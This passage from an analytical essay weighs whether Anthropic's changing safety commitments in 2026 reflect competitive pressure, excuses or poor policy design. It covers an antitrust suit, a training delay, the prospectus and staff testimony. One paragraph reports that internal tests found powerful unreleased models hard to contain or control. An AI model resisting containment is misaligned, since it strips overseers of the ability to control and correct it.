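Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to improve their products, because such agreements would leave customers with worse products. Amodei had therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regard the executives' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors.

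The suit makes coordination riskier whether or not it succeeds. Suppose two companies would each delay a model by two months if the other did. Each has to guess the other's plans unless they talk, and they may then have to defend that conversation in court. But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from testing its own models for longer. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver, and a company that blames the law for its own haste is making an excuse. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

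The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* agrees with the subscribers' suspicion, arguing that rules on testing would burden new companies more than Anthropic, which can afford them. It also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, receives some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The proposal may still be a good one, but a commercial motive is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluators.

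### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

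The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account, points out that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Investors also had some warning, because the prospectus filed in October had mentioned a delay of more than a month. The rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution, but it gives no sign that they punished it.

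Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay, since they never saw the original date and won't see the new one. The products already earning money kept to their schedule, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

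Amodei has also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. He therefore chose a wait four to six times as long for the rule that would also bind his rivals. This is roughly what the race models predict, but the comparison isn't clean, because he called the 14 days an experiment and may have left room for bargaining in his proposal to Congress.

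A company can gain from a model that it never sells. If Anthropic keeps a model from customers but uses it to build the next one, it loses revenue without falling behind in research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. The first-mover advantage may therefore begin when training ends, well before release. If so, holding back a product would slow a race less than it appears to.

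Amodei also described how caution can benefit a company financially even if no customer notices it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new recruits came because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A practice that helps a company hire one more outstanding researcher may be worth millions of dollars, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. Mowshowitz likes the effect but warns that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei gives no figures or names, so his account shows how a race to the top could work but not how often it has worked.

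### What Anthropic told investors

The share prospectus describes the pressure to release more plainly than the essays do. A draft that Reuters saw in September says that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also says that Anthropic must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, as Wang and Soni report. It doesn't say how much goes to safety, so investors can't compare the spending with its uncertain returns. The statement that the market "will reward" safety is also made without evidence, and it doesn't tell investors whether the reward would exceed the cost.

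The public version of October 26 goes further, according to Mowshowitz. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the slowdown has to cover the whole industry. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic plans to have AI build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The November delay went a little beyond what he had read in the prospectus, because Anthropic delayed alone.

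Some of the pressure on Anthropic to earn comes from its own contracts. It owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. That averages $11 billion to $16 billion a quarter, against revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the company can't let its sales stall for long. But it could have tested a model for another two months without going bankrupt or being stopped by shareholders. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its founders can outvote the other shareholders on most matters. It had more reason to fear losing its lead during the delay.

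### What employees say

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests have shown that these models are hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

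This testimony is important because employees see models that nobody outside can test, and many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. It also fits what Jacob Coxon said when he resigned. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. But "many employees" is imprecise, and those with the strongest fears are the most likely to talk to journalists. Employees' belief that a model is unsafe also doesn't explain why the company built it. Competition may be the reason, or managers may think the risk is smaller than their staff do.

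### Competition, excuses or badly designed promises

If competition pushes developers to weaken their promises, they should be more careful when they are ahead and when a rule binds everyone. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It held Mythos back while it had a lead, tied its new commitments to competitors' behavior, and asked for a longer wait for all developers than it imposed on itself. But competition did not force Anthropic to drop its promise, because no careless rival had overtaken it yet and it had the money to keep the promise.

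A more cynical reading is that the companies use rivals as an excuse for what they want to do anyway. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI lists several reasons for suspicion, according to Mowshowitz. After Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework to supplement its main one, it shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In Calvin's view, the bill would also have made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. A company that wants everyone to slow down should welcome a government with the power to enforce that. However, Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The late reports of 2025 fit the cynical reading better, because publishing a finished report on time would have been a very small burden.

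The original promises may also have been badly designed. Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone knew how to test for many of the dangers, and first revised it well before Kaplan complained about competitors. In 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because frequent testing left teams too little time to improve the tests. In version 3.0, it likewise calls a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an unnamed board member compared the old approach to tying oneself to the mast, but such a commitment is useful because you expect to be tempted later. Poor design is a good reason to replace the tests and the list of controls, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also dropped the promise to stop if the replacements failed.

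Bad design therefore explains much of the change in 2024, and fear of competitors is the best explanation for the end of the promise to pause. The timing of the May 2025 change still looks like convenience. Internal records could help check these judgments. If Anthropic's staff expected in February 2026 that Mythos would trigger a pause under the old policy, the new policy was a way to avoid that pause. If they expected Mythos to pass, the company had no immediate need to avoid the old policy.

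Outside evaluators could also apply the old and new policies to the same models. If both would allow the same releases, the new policy is mostly a better-written version of the old one. If the new policy allows models that the old one would have stopped, better design can't fully explain the change. The evaluators would then need to know how far ahead of its rivals the company was at each release. If it tested its models for eight weeks when it led by four months, but for only three weeks when a rival was level, that would suggest competition was the cause. If it tested for three weeks in both cases, it would look more like the company was using its rivals as an excuse.
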